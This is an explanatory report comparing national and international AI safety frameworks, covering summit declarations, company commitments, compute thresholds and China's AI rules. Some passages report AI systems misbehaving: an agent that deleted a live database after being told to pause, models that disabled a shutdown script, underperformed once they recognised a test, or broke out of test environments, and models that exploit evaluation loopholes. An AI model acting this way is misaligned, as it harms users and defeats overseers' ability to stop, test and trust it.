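# Bilateral and multilateral AI safety frameworks: national and global rules, talks between the United States and China, and how the regimes might be made compatible

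## What an AI safety framework is and what makes two of them compatible

An AI safety framework is a set of rules, commitments or procedures for limiting serious harm from artificial intelligence. States adopt them, alone or in groups, and so do companies. In recent years the European Union, China, South Korea and some US states have made laws for advanced AI, and several governments have set up institutes to test it. The United Nations, the Council of Europe and a new organization based in Shanghai have each begun their own work, and the United States and China have agreed to set up a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. A regime is the rules of one jurisdiction or treaty together with the bodies that apply them. Governments and international bodies developed these regimes mostly separately, but the same model can fall under several at once because companies offer their models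 across borders.

### Frontier models

Most of the frameworks discussed here aim at frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and analysing images. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) points out that there is no single accepted definition of the frontier. There are two competing approaches. Companies that signed safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit used a relative test, under which a frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. Several governments instead go by the amount of computation used in training.

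*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026), a Chinese-led study with a co-lead from Cambridge, draws the boundary by capability and sets no numerical threshold, on the grounds that the boundary shifts with the tools and permissions a model receives as well as with the model itself. This approach is probably more accurate, but it is harder to apply because someone must test the model first, and two testers may disagree. A threshold based on computation gives a developer an answer before training starts.

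### Training compute

A language model consists largely of parameters, numbers that the training process adjusts until the model predicts text well. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations the whole process takes, in units called FLOP (floating-point operations). *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) gives the usual estimate:

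C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six counts the operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an example, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is estimated by multiplying those two numbers and then multiplying by six, which gives about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The EU presumes that a model is among the most capable above 10²⁵ FLOP, about 130 times as much, according to the European Commission's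 *General FAQ*. Compute can also be estimated from hardware use. A second model in the guidelines has only 1 billion parameters but trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, which comes to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The smaller model used almost nine times as much compute as the larger one, so the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to training compute.

Lawmakers are interested in compute because it predicts capability fairly well. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that a model's prediction error fell along a regular curve as compute grew. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) then found that developers do best when they increase parameters and training tokens at nearly the same rate. Doubling both takes four times the compute.

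The measure has known gaps. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that compute can be counted by established methods and that data centre operators could check the count. It also notes that better algorithms get the same capability from less compute, and that the count doesn't show how many people will use the model or for what. It concludes that compute works best as an inexpensive first filter. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that the legal thresholds ignore inference, the computing a model does when people use it. A developer can stay under a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a trained model, or using a lot of compute for inference. Two regimes with the same threshold would therefore have the same gaps, but a number with a common formula is still among the easiest things for regimes to share.

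### Harms that cross borders

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as lost jobs. Frameworks for frontier models mostly cover severe risks of the first two kinds. There is direct evidence of AI use in cyberattacks, because companies' own security analyses show criminals and state-associated groups using AI tools in their operations. For biological weapons, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests before release had failed to rule out meaningful help to novices. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside effective human direction, is the least settled of these risks, and the World Internet Conference acknowledges that the conditions that might trigger it remain poorly understood.

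AI can cause harm without anyone intending it. The World Internet Conference recounts that in July 2025 an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes. The damage was limited to one company, but a similar error in software that serves customers in many countries would cause damage across borders.

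*Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), makes the general argument that a country acting alone may fail completely against a problem that crosses borders, because its regulators have no power outside its territory. Smallpox is one of its examples. Various countries had a vaccine in the 19th century, but travellers kept bringing the disease back. It disappeared only after a joint programme under the World Health Organization, which declared it eradicated in 1980.

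AI crosses borders more easily than a virus. An attacker can work from abroad, and once a developer publishes a model's parameters, making it an open-weight model, anyone can download it and no government can recall the copies. A country also cannot count on its neighbours for a warning. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

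### Kinds of framework

Frameworks differ first in legal force. A law binds people and companies within a jurisdiction. A treaty binds the states that join it, and usually applies to companies only through each state's own law. A political declaration announces governments' intentions, which no court will enforce. A technical standard, issued by a recognised body, sets out how to do or measure something, and compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

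The last kind of framework is a set of promises made by a company. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each name levels of dangerous capability in advance and promise to strengthen security and limit release when a model reaches one. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated documents setting out such promises in 2025.

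*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hard law, which legislatures and executives make, from soft law, which covers standards, codes and principles. Most risk management for frontier models is still voluntary, but Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn company practices into legal duties. A legally binding framework is not necessarily more demanding than a voluntary one, since a treaty may require only "appropriate measures" while a company's commitment specifies tests in detail.

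Frameworks also differ in how many states are party to them. A national framework comes from one state, a bilateral one from two, and a multilateral one from many, often through an international organization. The OECD treats these as a continuum, and countries commonly use several at once. Canada and the United States, for example, have had a bilateral air quality agreement since 1991 and also take part in wider environmental programmes.

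### The ladder of compatibility

Compatibility is the degree to which following one regime helps, or at least does not hinder, following another. According to APEC, the forum of Pacific economies, New Zealand's government describes regulatory cooperation as a spectrum that runs from acting alone, through informal contact, to full harmonization. This report divides compatibility into six levels, from lowest to highest: coexistence, shared vocabulary, crosswalk, mutual recognition, harmonization and common institution. Car and aircraft regulation includes an example of each.

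In **coexistence**, two sets of rules differ, but a company can obey both. *Cheaper cars ahead*, from CBT News, describes how carmakers have traditionally built separate versions of the same vehicle for the United States and Europe because their lighting, emissions and pedestrian safety rules differ. The OECD divides the cost of meeting different rules into finding out what each country requires, changing the product, and proving to each authority that it conforms. The level below coexistence is outright conflict, where obeying one law means breaking another.

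Compatible frameworks use the same words for the same things. The EU–US aviation safety agreement (text from EASA, 2018) starts with definitions, so that "airworthiness approval" means the same thing to both parties. AI laws often lack shared definitions. *Position* (2026), a paper on connecting AI rules, gives the example of "fairness", which two jurisdictions may define so differently that a system can meet one definition and fail the other. One may mean that qualified people in every group have an equal chance of a favourable decision, and the other that every group receives such decisions at the same rate.

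A **crosswalk** is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. In aviation, EASA publishes something similar with its *EU–USA Bilateral Agreement*, a list of "Significant Standards Differences" that shows manufacturers where American and European rules differ. A crosswalk saves work, but it does not give anyone the right to sell a product.

**Mutual recognition** means that each side accepts the other's tests or approvals as if they were its own. Under the same aviation agreement, in force since May 2011, some approvals by one authority count in the other's system with no further technical review. Others get a quick second approval, and riskier projects are reviewed more closely. Recognition can also cover test results alone, as in the OECD's scheme for accepting chemical safety data across borders. The OECD estimates that this scheme saves more than €309 million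 a year. Recognizing another country's rules is much rarer.

**Harmonization** means that several jurisdictions adopt the same rule. In June 2026, for example, a UN forum approved the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, with support from the United States, China, the EU, Japan, Britain and Canada (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). It requires manufacturers to submit to safety audits, record data for investigators, and show that the system drives at least as well as a competent human.

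A **common institution** is a single body that makes or applies the rules for everyone. EASA is an example. It began work in September 2003 with the task of keeping aviation safety uniform across Europe, according to the U.S. Commercial Service. Such a body addresses a weakness of the rung below, since the OECD warns that common rules rarely lead to common enforcement.

Each rung usually needs more trust than the last. Agreeing on definitions requires little. A country that accepts a foreign certificate admits a product its own inspectors have not examined, and the OECD finds that recognition agreements work only where the rules are already close and confidence in the other side's regulators is high. In August 2025 the United States and the EU announced, in a joint statement published by the US Department of Commerce, that they intended to recognize each other's car standards. The head of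 the European Transport Safety Council replied that the EU had "waved the white flag on road safety". The Spokesman-Review reported the objection alongside the road death tolls for 2024, which were about 39,300 in the United States and 19,800 in the EU. Those totals also reflect how far and how fast people drive, so they are weak evidence about the safety of the cars, but they still make recognition hard to defend in public.

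Unlike cars, AI models can learn to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Bengio and colleagues report that both have become more common. An honest laboratory can therefore issue a wrong result, and a government that doubts its own tests has little reason to rely on a rival's. When parties do not trust each other, they need verification, a way for each to check that the other is keeping the agreement.

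The ladder has an exception that matters for the United States and China. Two UN agreements govern car rules. Under the 1958 agreement, a country chooses which regulations to adopt, and its only obligation is to accept other members' approvals under those regulations, according to *The 58 Agreement* (2015) from the carmakers' association OICA. The parallel 1998 agreement produces common rules but does not provide for recognition of approvals. The UN's record of the 1998 agreement shows that the United States joined in 1999 and China in 2000, and the registry GlobalAutoRegs lists both as parties to that agreement only. The two countries can therefore write a safety rule together while each continues to do its own testing. Rivals may find it easier to agree on common rules than to accept each other's approvals.

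Under the 1958 agreement, two countries can have the same rules for brakes and different rules for headlamps. AI regimes can also match on some duties and differ on others. For example, two regimes might require the same incident report on the same deadline, while one orders a developer to hand over technical records that the other forbids it to send abroad. Compatibility therefore has to be assessed duty by duty, because a single verdict on the two regimes would hide both the match and the conflict.

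Closer harmonization also has drawbacks. It leaves a country less free to suit its rules to its own conditions, and a bad common rule does harm in every country that adopts it. The OECD also observes that cooperation is easier between economies of unequal size, where one adopts the other's rules. When the two are similar in size, an international text that belongs to neither can help.

### Official and unofficial talks

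Governments work toward compatible frameworks through both official and unofficial talks. Official talks, which diplomats call Track 1, are meetings between governments. Unofficial talks, or Track 2, bring together scholars, former officials, company staff and other experts who have no authority to speak for a state. *Track 1.5 Diplomacy*, from the Institute for Regional Security, describes a form in between, in which a private organization brings together serving officials and outside thinkers.

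Only official talks can commit a government. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, unofficial talks are useful when formal channels are blocked, or when those channels work but need new ideas. Participants can try out a definition or a method of inspection without anyone reading it as a concession. Results tend to be slow. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy, an American group that has run a dialogue on the Taiwan Strait since the missile crisis of the mid-1990s, writes in *Track 1.5 and Track 2 Diplomacy* that the value lies in meeting regularly, which lets ideas gradually take hold. Organizations that hold such dialogues have an interest in reporting that they work, and an official position can seldom be traced to an unofficial paper.

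## Shared principles and the first AI safety summits, 2019 to 2025

Governments started with principles because these required less trust between them than shared tests or approvals. Between 2019 and 2025 they adopted eight main international texts on AI, none of them legally binding. Only two had the backing of both the United States and China.

### The OECD, G20 and UNESCO texts

On 22 May 2019, the OECD's 36 members and six other countries, including Argentina and Brazil, signed up to a set of AI principles (OECD, 2019). The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets out five principles: AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent, be robust and secure, and have someone accountable for it. It also makes five recommendations to governments, including funding research and working with other countries.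 OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but countries are expected to do their best to follow them.

Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019) reported that the United States signed the OECD text and China did not. China joined by another route less than three weeks later, when the G20, a group of large economies that includes both countries, attached the text to a ministers' statement in Japan with few changes. But the G20 (2019) "supports" the five principles and only "takes note of" the recommendations, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging them without endorsing them. Those recommendations, in which governments would promise to develop common technical standards and comparable measurements, would have done the most to connect national regimes.

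The two texts have since diverged. In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down an AI system that risks causing undue harm. The G20's 2019 annex has no such passage.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, reached many more countries than the OECD. All 193 members, including China, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. The United States was not a member at the time and rejoined in 2023. The text is in places more specific than the OECD's. Inter Press Service highlighted its line against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and noted that states apply the text voluntarily. China accepted that line although its police run one of the world's largest camera networks. Accepting it commits a government to little,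 because nobody is responsible for deciding what counts as mass surveillance.

### The Hiroshima Process and its reporting form

The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, addressed companies directly through the Hiroshima AI Process, which it launched at its May 2023 summit. By December, its ministers had adopted guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* provides "voluntary guidance" in 11 actions, which include finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly, and helping people recognize AI-generated content.

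In February 2025, the OECD launched a questionnaire based on the code. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the first 24 filings. The form had 39 questions in seven sections, and companies could choose what to cover and how much to write. The filings ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organizations described company-wide practices, one concentrated on specific models, and ten mixed the two, which made the filings hard to compare. Few gave figures such as error rates, and most didn't separate what they already did from what they planned. The form was partly to blame, because many of its questions were about whether a company did something, not how.

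Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is an example of a filing with little detail. Most of its answers refer the reader to a section of the company's own website, and the answer on whether Anthropic uses incident reports to identify risks is just "yes". Some answers are more substantive, such as one describing an agreement with other developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The linked pages may be detailed, but Bogen and colleagues point out that such pages can change after the filing, which makes it hard to follow a company's practices over time. They did find that companies benefited internally from the reporting process, because it made them consolidate policies and clarify who was responsible for what.

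By 19 November 2026 the OECD listed 60 filings, including repeats. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea had each filed twice. No filings came from China. Under the rules that Bogen and colleagues describe, an organization must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD recommendation. China is in none of these groups, so its companies apparently could not file. Mistral, the leading French developer, was eligible, and in May the OECD (2026) listed it among more than 50 organizations that had pledged to file. It had not appeared among the filings six months later.

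A second version of the form, released that May, has separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications on them, or use them, which should make the answers easier to compare. The OECD publishes filings without reviewing them and warns that filing is not equivalent to complying with any other framework, though a company may be able to reuse its answers when it reports to a regulator.

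### Bletchley, November 2023

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government.

Unlike the earlier principles, the declaration deals specifically with frontier models, which it defines by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. It names two sources of danger, deliberate misuse and unintended problems in controlling a model. The governments were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

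They promised much less than this language might suggest. They resolved to identify shared risks, build their own policies in response, support an international network of research on frontier safety, and meet again in 2024. The declaration sets no limits on models, requires no reporting, and expressly allows approaches to differ with national circumstances. The short text uses "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" several times.

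It still mattered that the United States and China both agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They have most of the world's frontier developers, and each had reason to suspect that the other's talk of safety was a way to slow a competitor down. After Bletchley, an official from either side could raise loss of control or AI-assisted weapons without first establishing that the subject was legitimate, because both governments had already agreed in writing that it was. This gain is modest and hard to measure. The two governments held their first official talks on AI six months later, though crediting the declaration with that would be a stretch.

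The next day, ten countries and the EU met ten companies to discuss testing models before and after release. China had joined the agreement about what the risks were, but it was not among the participants listed in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, and had no part in the testing plan. The governments there planned to work with others that had "aligned interests", share test results where they could do so securely, and move towards common testing methods. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute as a first contribution.

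### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

At the next summit, hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The policy database AGORA holds the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025.

The main element of such a framework is a set of thresholds, defined in advance, beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it. Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that gives someone with no training in biology substantial help in making a known pathogen. The company would test for that ability before release and, as appropriate, during training, and monitor how close the model was to the threshold. If the model reached it, the company would add safeguards, such as training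 the model to refuse certain requests and protecting its parameters from theft, and then assess the remaining risk. If no safeguard could bring that risk back below the threshold, the company has promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

The companies choose their own thresholds. They can define them by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or how people will use the model, and they should explain their choice and give examples. The text also states that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, which rules out purely rhetorical thresholds, at least on paper.

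Only one Chinese company, Zhipu (now Z.ai), was among the 16. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the commitments' creators had approached other Chinese firms, and argues that their absence did not necessarily mean they lacked interest. Chinese developers later made similar promises at home. MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025 along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic, bringing the total to 20.

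Twelve of the 20 signatories have published a framework, according to the December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American group that evaluates AI models. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names the other eight. IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and all three Chinese signatories had published nothing similar. Zhipu still had no framework in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which also urged Mistral to publish one. The institute campaigns for stricter AI safety, but seven outside experts assigned the index's grades.

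Sixty percent of signatories have kept the promise to publish, a better record than one might expect from a pledge with no penalty. The promise to stop has fared worse. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as their models approached red lines, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. This may not breach the Seoul commitments, which let companies change their approach if they publish their reasons. Companies also have a clear motive, since pausing alone gives the lead to competitors that continue. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, but only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on terms that each can verify.

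Governments made a parallel promise in Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, such as the point at which a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. The UK government announced that 27 nations would take part, not including China. Common thresholds would have let companies and regulators in different countries test models against the same standard, but the statement from the Paris summit nine months later contained none.

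### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the third summit, with India as co-chair, and called it the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the title. The summit's agenda included more on jobs, energy use, public-interest AI and access for poorer countries. About 60 countries and organizations, including China, India and the EU, signed the closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

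Britain and the United States had nearly opposite objections to the statement. A British government spokesperson said that London agreed with much of it but thought it was not clear enough in practical terms about global governance and did not do enough to address the harder questions of national security. The United States was turning against the kind of international oversight that the summits had set out to build, a position clearest in Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies, and warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian states.

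China's signature is weak evidence that Beijing had become keener on safety than Washington. The statement committed its signatories to almost nothing, and its emphasis on access for developing countries matched what Chinese diplomats were already arguing for. Still, China had signed a broad international text on AI that the United States had not, the reverse of their positions on the second day at Bletchley.

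### What later rules could use

| Text | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | May 2019 | Yes | No |
| G20 principles | June 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| UNESCO recommendation | November 2021 | No | Yes |
| G7 Hiroshima code | 2023 | Yes | No |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley statement on testing | November 2023 | Yes | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | Yes | No |
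| Paris statement | February 2025 | No | Yes |

Three of the gaps exist because China belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7 and the United States was then outside UNESCO. The other three are more revealing, and two of them are China's absence from the entries on testing and thresholds, the most practical subjects on the list.

The most durable product of these years is probably the OECD's definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions. The OECD says that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the UN all use this definition in their rules or guidance. This puts those regimes on the ladder's second rung, shared vocabulary, and spares a company from arguing in each place about whether its product is AI. But the definition covers spam filters as well as frontier models, so lawmakers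 had to decide for themselves which models are dangerous enough to need special rules.

Legislation now uses documents like the Seoul frameworks as a source and point of reference, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria each. Companies that wrote a framework voluntarily have already done some of the work needed to comply with laws that require one.

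What counts as "severe" or "intolerable" remained open, as did who would check. The Future of Life Institute found that even the fuller frameworks of 2026 sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who has authority to decide. The Seoul text may even make the regimes less compatible, because companies are to set their thresholds with input from their home governments, as appropriate. Zhipu would consult Beijing and OpenAI would consult Washington, and the commitments include no provision for the two governments to compare their advice.

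## China's rules for AI models, 2023 to 2026

Since August 2023, a year before the EU's AI Act came into force, China has required companies to file public chatbots and similar services with the government. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. Chinese policy addressed severe risks, such as AI helping people make biological weapons, later and mostly through guidance and voluntary commitments.

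### How a model reaches the public

The basic rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They do not cover research and development, or a company's use of a model that the public cannot use. A developer can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without filing anything under these rules.

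A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC has applied that description broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. The provider tests its training data, model and safeguards, then submits the results to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews them and can test the service itself before the national office decides. If the CAC accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list and the provider can launch. A company that builds its product on another provider's filed model goes through a lighter registration.

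After launch, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Because the CAC can withhold acceptance of a filing, the process works much like licensing, although the word "filing" suggests a notification.

### The tests behind the filing

The tests come from the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which has been in force since 1 November 2025. It builds on a February 2024 document of the same name from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, so following it is formally optional, but it exists to support filing, and a provider that ignored it would struggle to get its filing accepted. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped to draft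 it.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", which range from inciting subversion and harming the national image to promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to other people's rights, including privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The provider builds three banks of questions, updates them at least monthly, and draws samples from them:

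| Test | Size of bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | At least 2,000 questions | At least 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last test checks whether a model refuses too much. Its questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and the model can decline no more than 15 in a sample of 300. The model has to give acceptable answers, so a company can't pass by training it to avoid politics altogether.

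The provider must also test its training data. It samples each source before and after collecting from it, and drops the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". People then check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. The provider must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and update it weekly.

The 31 risks do not include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, or loss of control. A question about making a weapon might count as promoting terrorism or endangering national security, but the standard does not require anyone to test whether a model can give real technical help. The pass mark would also be too lenient for such a test. A chatbot can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable for rudeness or wrong dates but not for working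 instructions for growing a pathogen.

Other parts of the standard would suit a frontier model better. Providers must look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), audit the software they build on, and repeat their safety assessment after an important update. It is unclear how strictly companies follow these requirements. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

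### The safety governance frameworks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, published in September 2024, addresses a wider range of risks and matches them by type with technical countermeasures. Version 2.0 followed a year later. Sheehan and Singer note that it is not binding, but that the CAC guided the project and that Alibaba, Huawei and leading research laboratories contributed.

Version 2.0 covers both misuse and loss of control. TC260 was concerned that extremists could use AI systems, including those that look up outside documents as they answer, to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Its main remedy was to keep sensitive material out of the training data. To address loss of control, version 2.0 calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in extreme situations.

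Version 2.0 was also, according to Sheehan and Singer, the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. This matters because Chinese companies publish so many of them. A criminal can retrain a downloaded model for malicious use, and a model's flaws can spread to every product built on it. But version 2.0 proposes little more than better assessment of how flaws spread, and its emergency switches wouldn't work on downloaded copies.

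TC260's frameworks have practical effects because the committee also writes standards. It published a draft plan of the standards needed for version 1.0 four months after the framework, and the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by autumn 2025. Version 2.0 included a scheme for grading risk by a system's level of intelligence, its use and its scale. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the scheme as having five levels. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help turn the scheme into a formal standard. Labelling was an easier subject than biological weapons, though, so standards on harder subjects may not follow as quickly.

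The current version is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which officials released at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week in Jinan on 14 September, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). It is much more specific about models that act on their own. Citing industry reports, TC260 describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did worse once they recognized a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. It concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can interrupt these systems and whether safety tests still work. TC260 also writes in the preface that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace. A new appendix covers managing the risks of agents.

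Xi Jinping supports the change. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, says Xi called in July 2026 for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under control. Version 3.0 repeats these four measures in the same order in its principle on preventing loss of control.

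China still does not support slowing AI development. Version 3.0 calls development the first priority, and when American AI leaders renewed calls for a slower pace that September, China's foreign ministry dismissed them as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). TC260 also lists other countries' export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software, while the US government regards those controls as a security measure. A crosswalk between American and Chinese lists of AI risks would therefore show many matches on deception and cyberattacks, but a direct conflict on export controls.

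### Company promises and the Shanghai red lines

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments. One of the industry ministry's research institutes, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), organized the commitments. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test models before release by attacking them as an adversary would, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and study frontier risks. Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments of the same year. The main omission is Seoul's system of thresholds.

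The companies repeated the promises at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. DeepSeek, the country's best-known developer, had joined the first round seven months earlier but did not take part in this one. Its absence is not a good sign for the promises, and nobody is required to check whether signatories keep them.

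At the same conference, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which does include thresholds. For each danger, a yellow line serves as an early warning and a red line marks intolerable risk. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where developers can deploy it routinely and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, they should add safeguards and control who gets access. Beyond the red line, they should suspend development, deployment or both.

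The two organizations tested recent Chinese and foreign models for seven kinds of risk: cyber offence, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research by AI, deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems. No model crossed a red line. That result covers models from mid-2025 and is out of date, but the method is still useful because a Western company could add it to its safety framework almost unchanged. But the method has no legal force, and Shanghai AI Laboratory is not one of the main commercial developers that would have to forgo a release.

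### Laws and rules since January 2026

China has no general AI law. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time and commits the state to support research and computing infrastructure and to improve ethics rules, risk monitoring and oversight. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* finds that the new clause adds no binding duties for developers. It serves instead as a legal basis for later rules. Separate regulations set deadlines for reporting serious cybersecurity incidents. Scholars continue to draft model AI laws, and a group based at Nanjing University produced the third such proposal in 2026, but these drafts have no official authority.

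The most detailed new duties concern AI companions, services that imitate a human personality and form emotional ties with users. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final rules require parental consent for users under 14 and ban virtual partners for all minors. According to the University of Cologne, a provider must also carry out a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, or when it reaches 1,000,000 registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The EU's presumption for the most capable models depends on training compute rather than the number of users, so a model could fall under only one of the two regimes, for example if it is small but has many users.

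Agents have received more official attention than any other frontier subject, though little binding law covers them so far. On 8 May the CAC and two other government bodies issued implementation opinions on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) describes the opinions as the first Chinese policy to treat agents as a separate subject. Such opinions direct officials and industry, and detailed rules usually follow separately. A standards body then mapped 11 threats from agents in a 90-page report and proposed eight new standards.

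On 4 November, 20 organizations led by CAICT, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, released a voluntary convention on AI agents. The convention resembles an industrial plan at least as much as a safety agreement. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures. Some concern security, such as ways to verify agents and stronger defences against attack, and others concern commerce, such as faster adoption in manufacturing and making different companies' agents work together.

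None of these measures singles out frontier models by capability or compute. In October China also introduced export controls on AI, which could affect what its companies share abroad. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* concludes, however, that the controls don't mean the end of open-weight releases.

### CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, is China's closest equivalent to Britain's AI Safety Institute. Leading Chinese institutions launched it around the Paris summit of February 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). It is a network of existing organizations, including Tsinghua University, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and is not structured much like a government agency.

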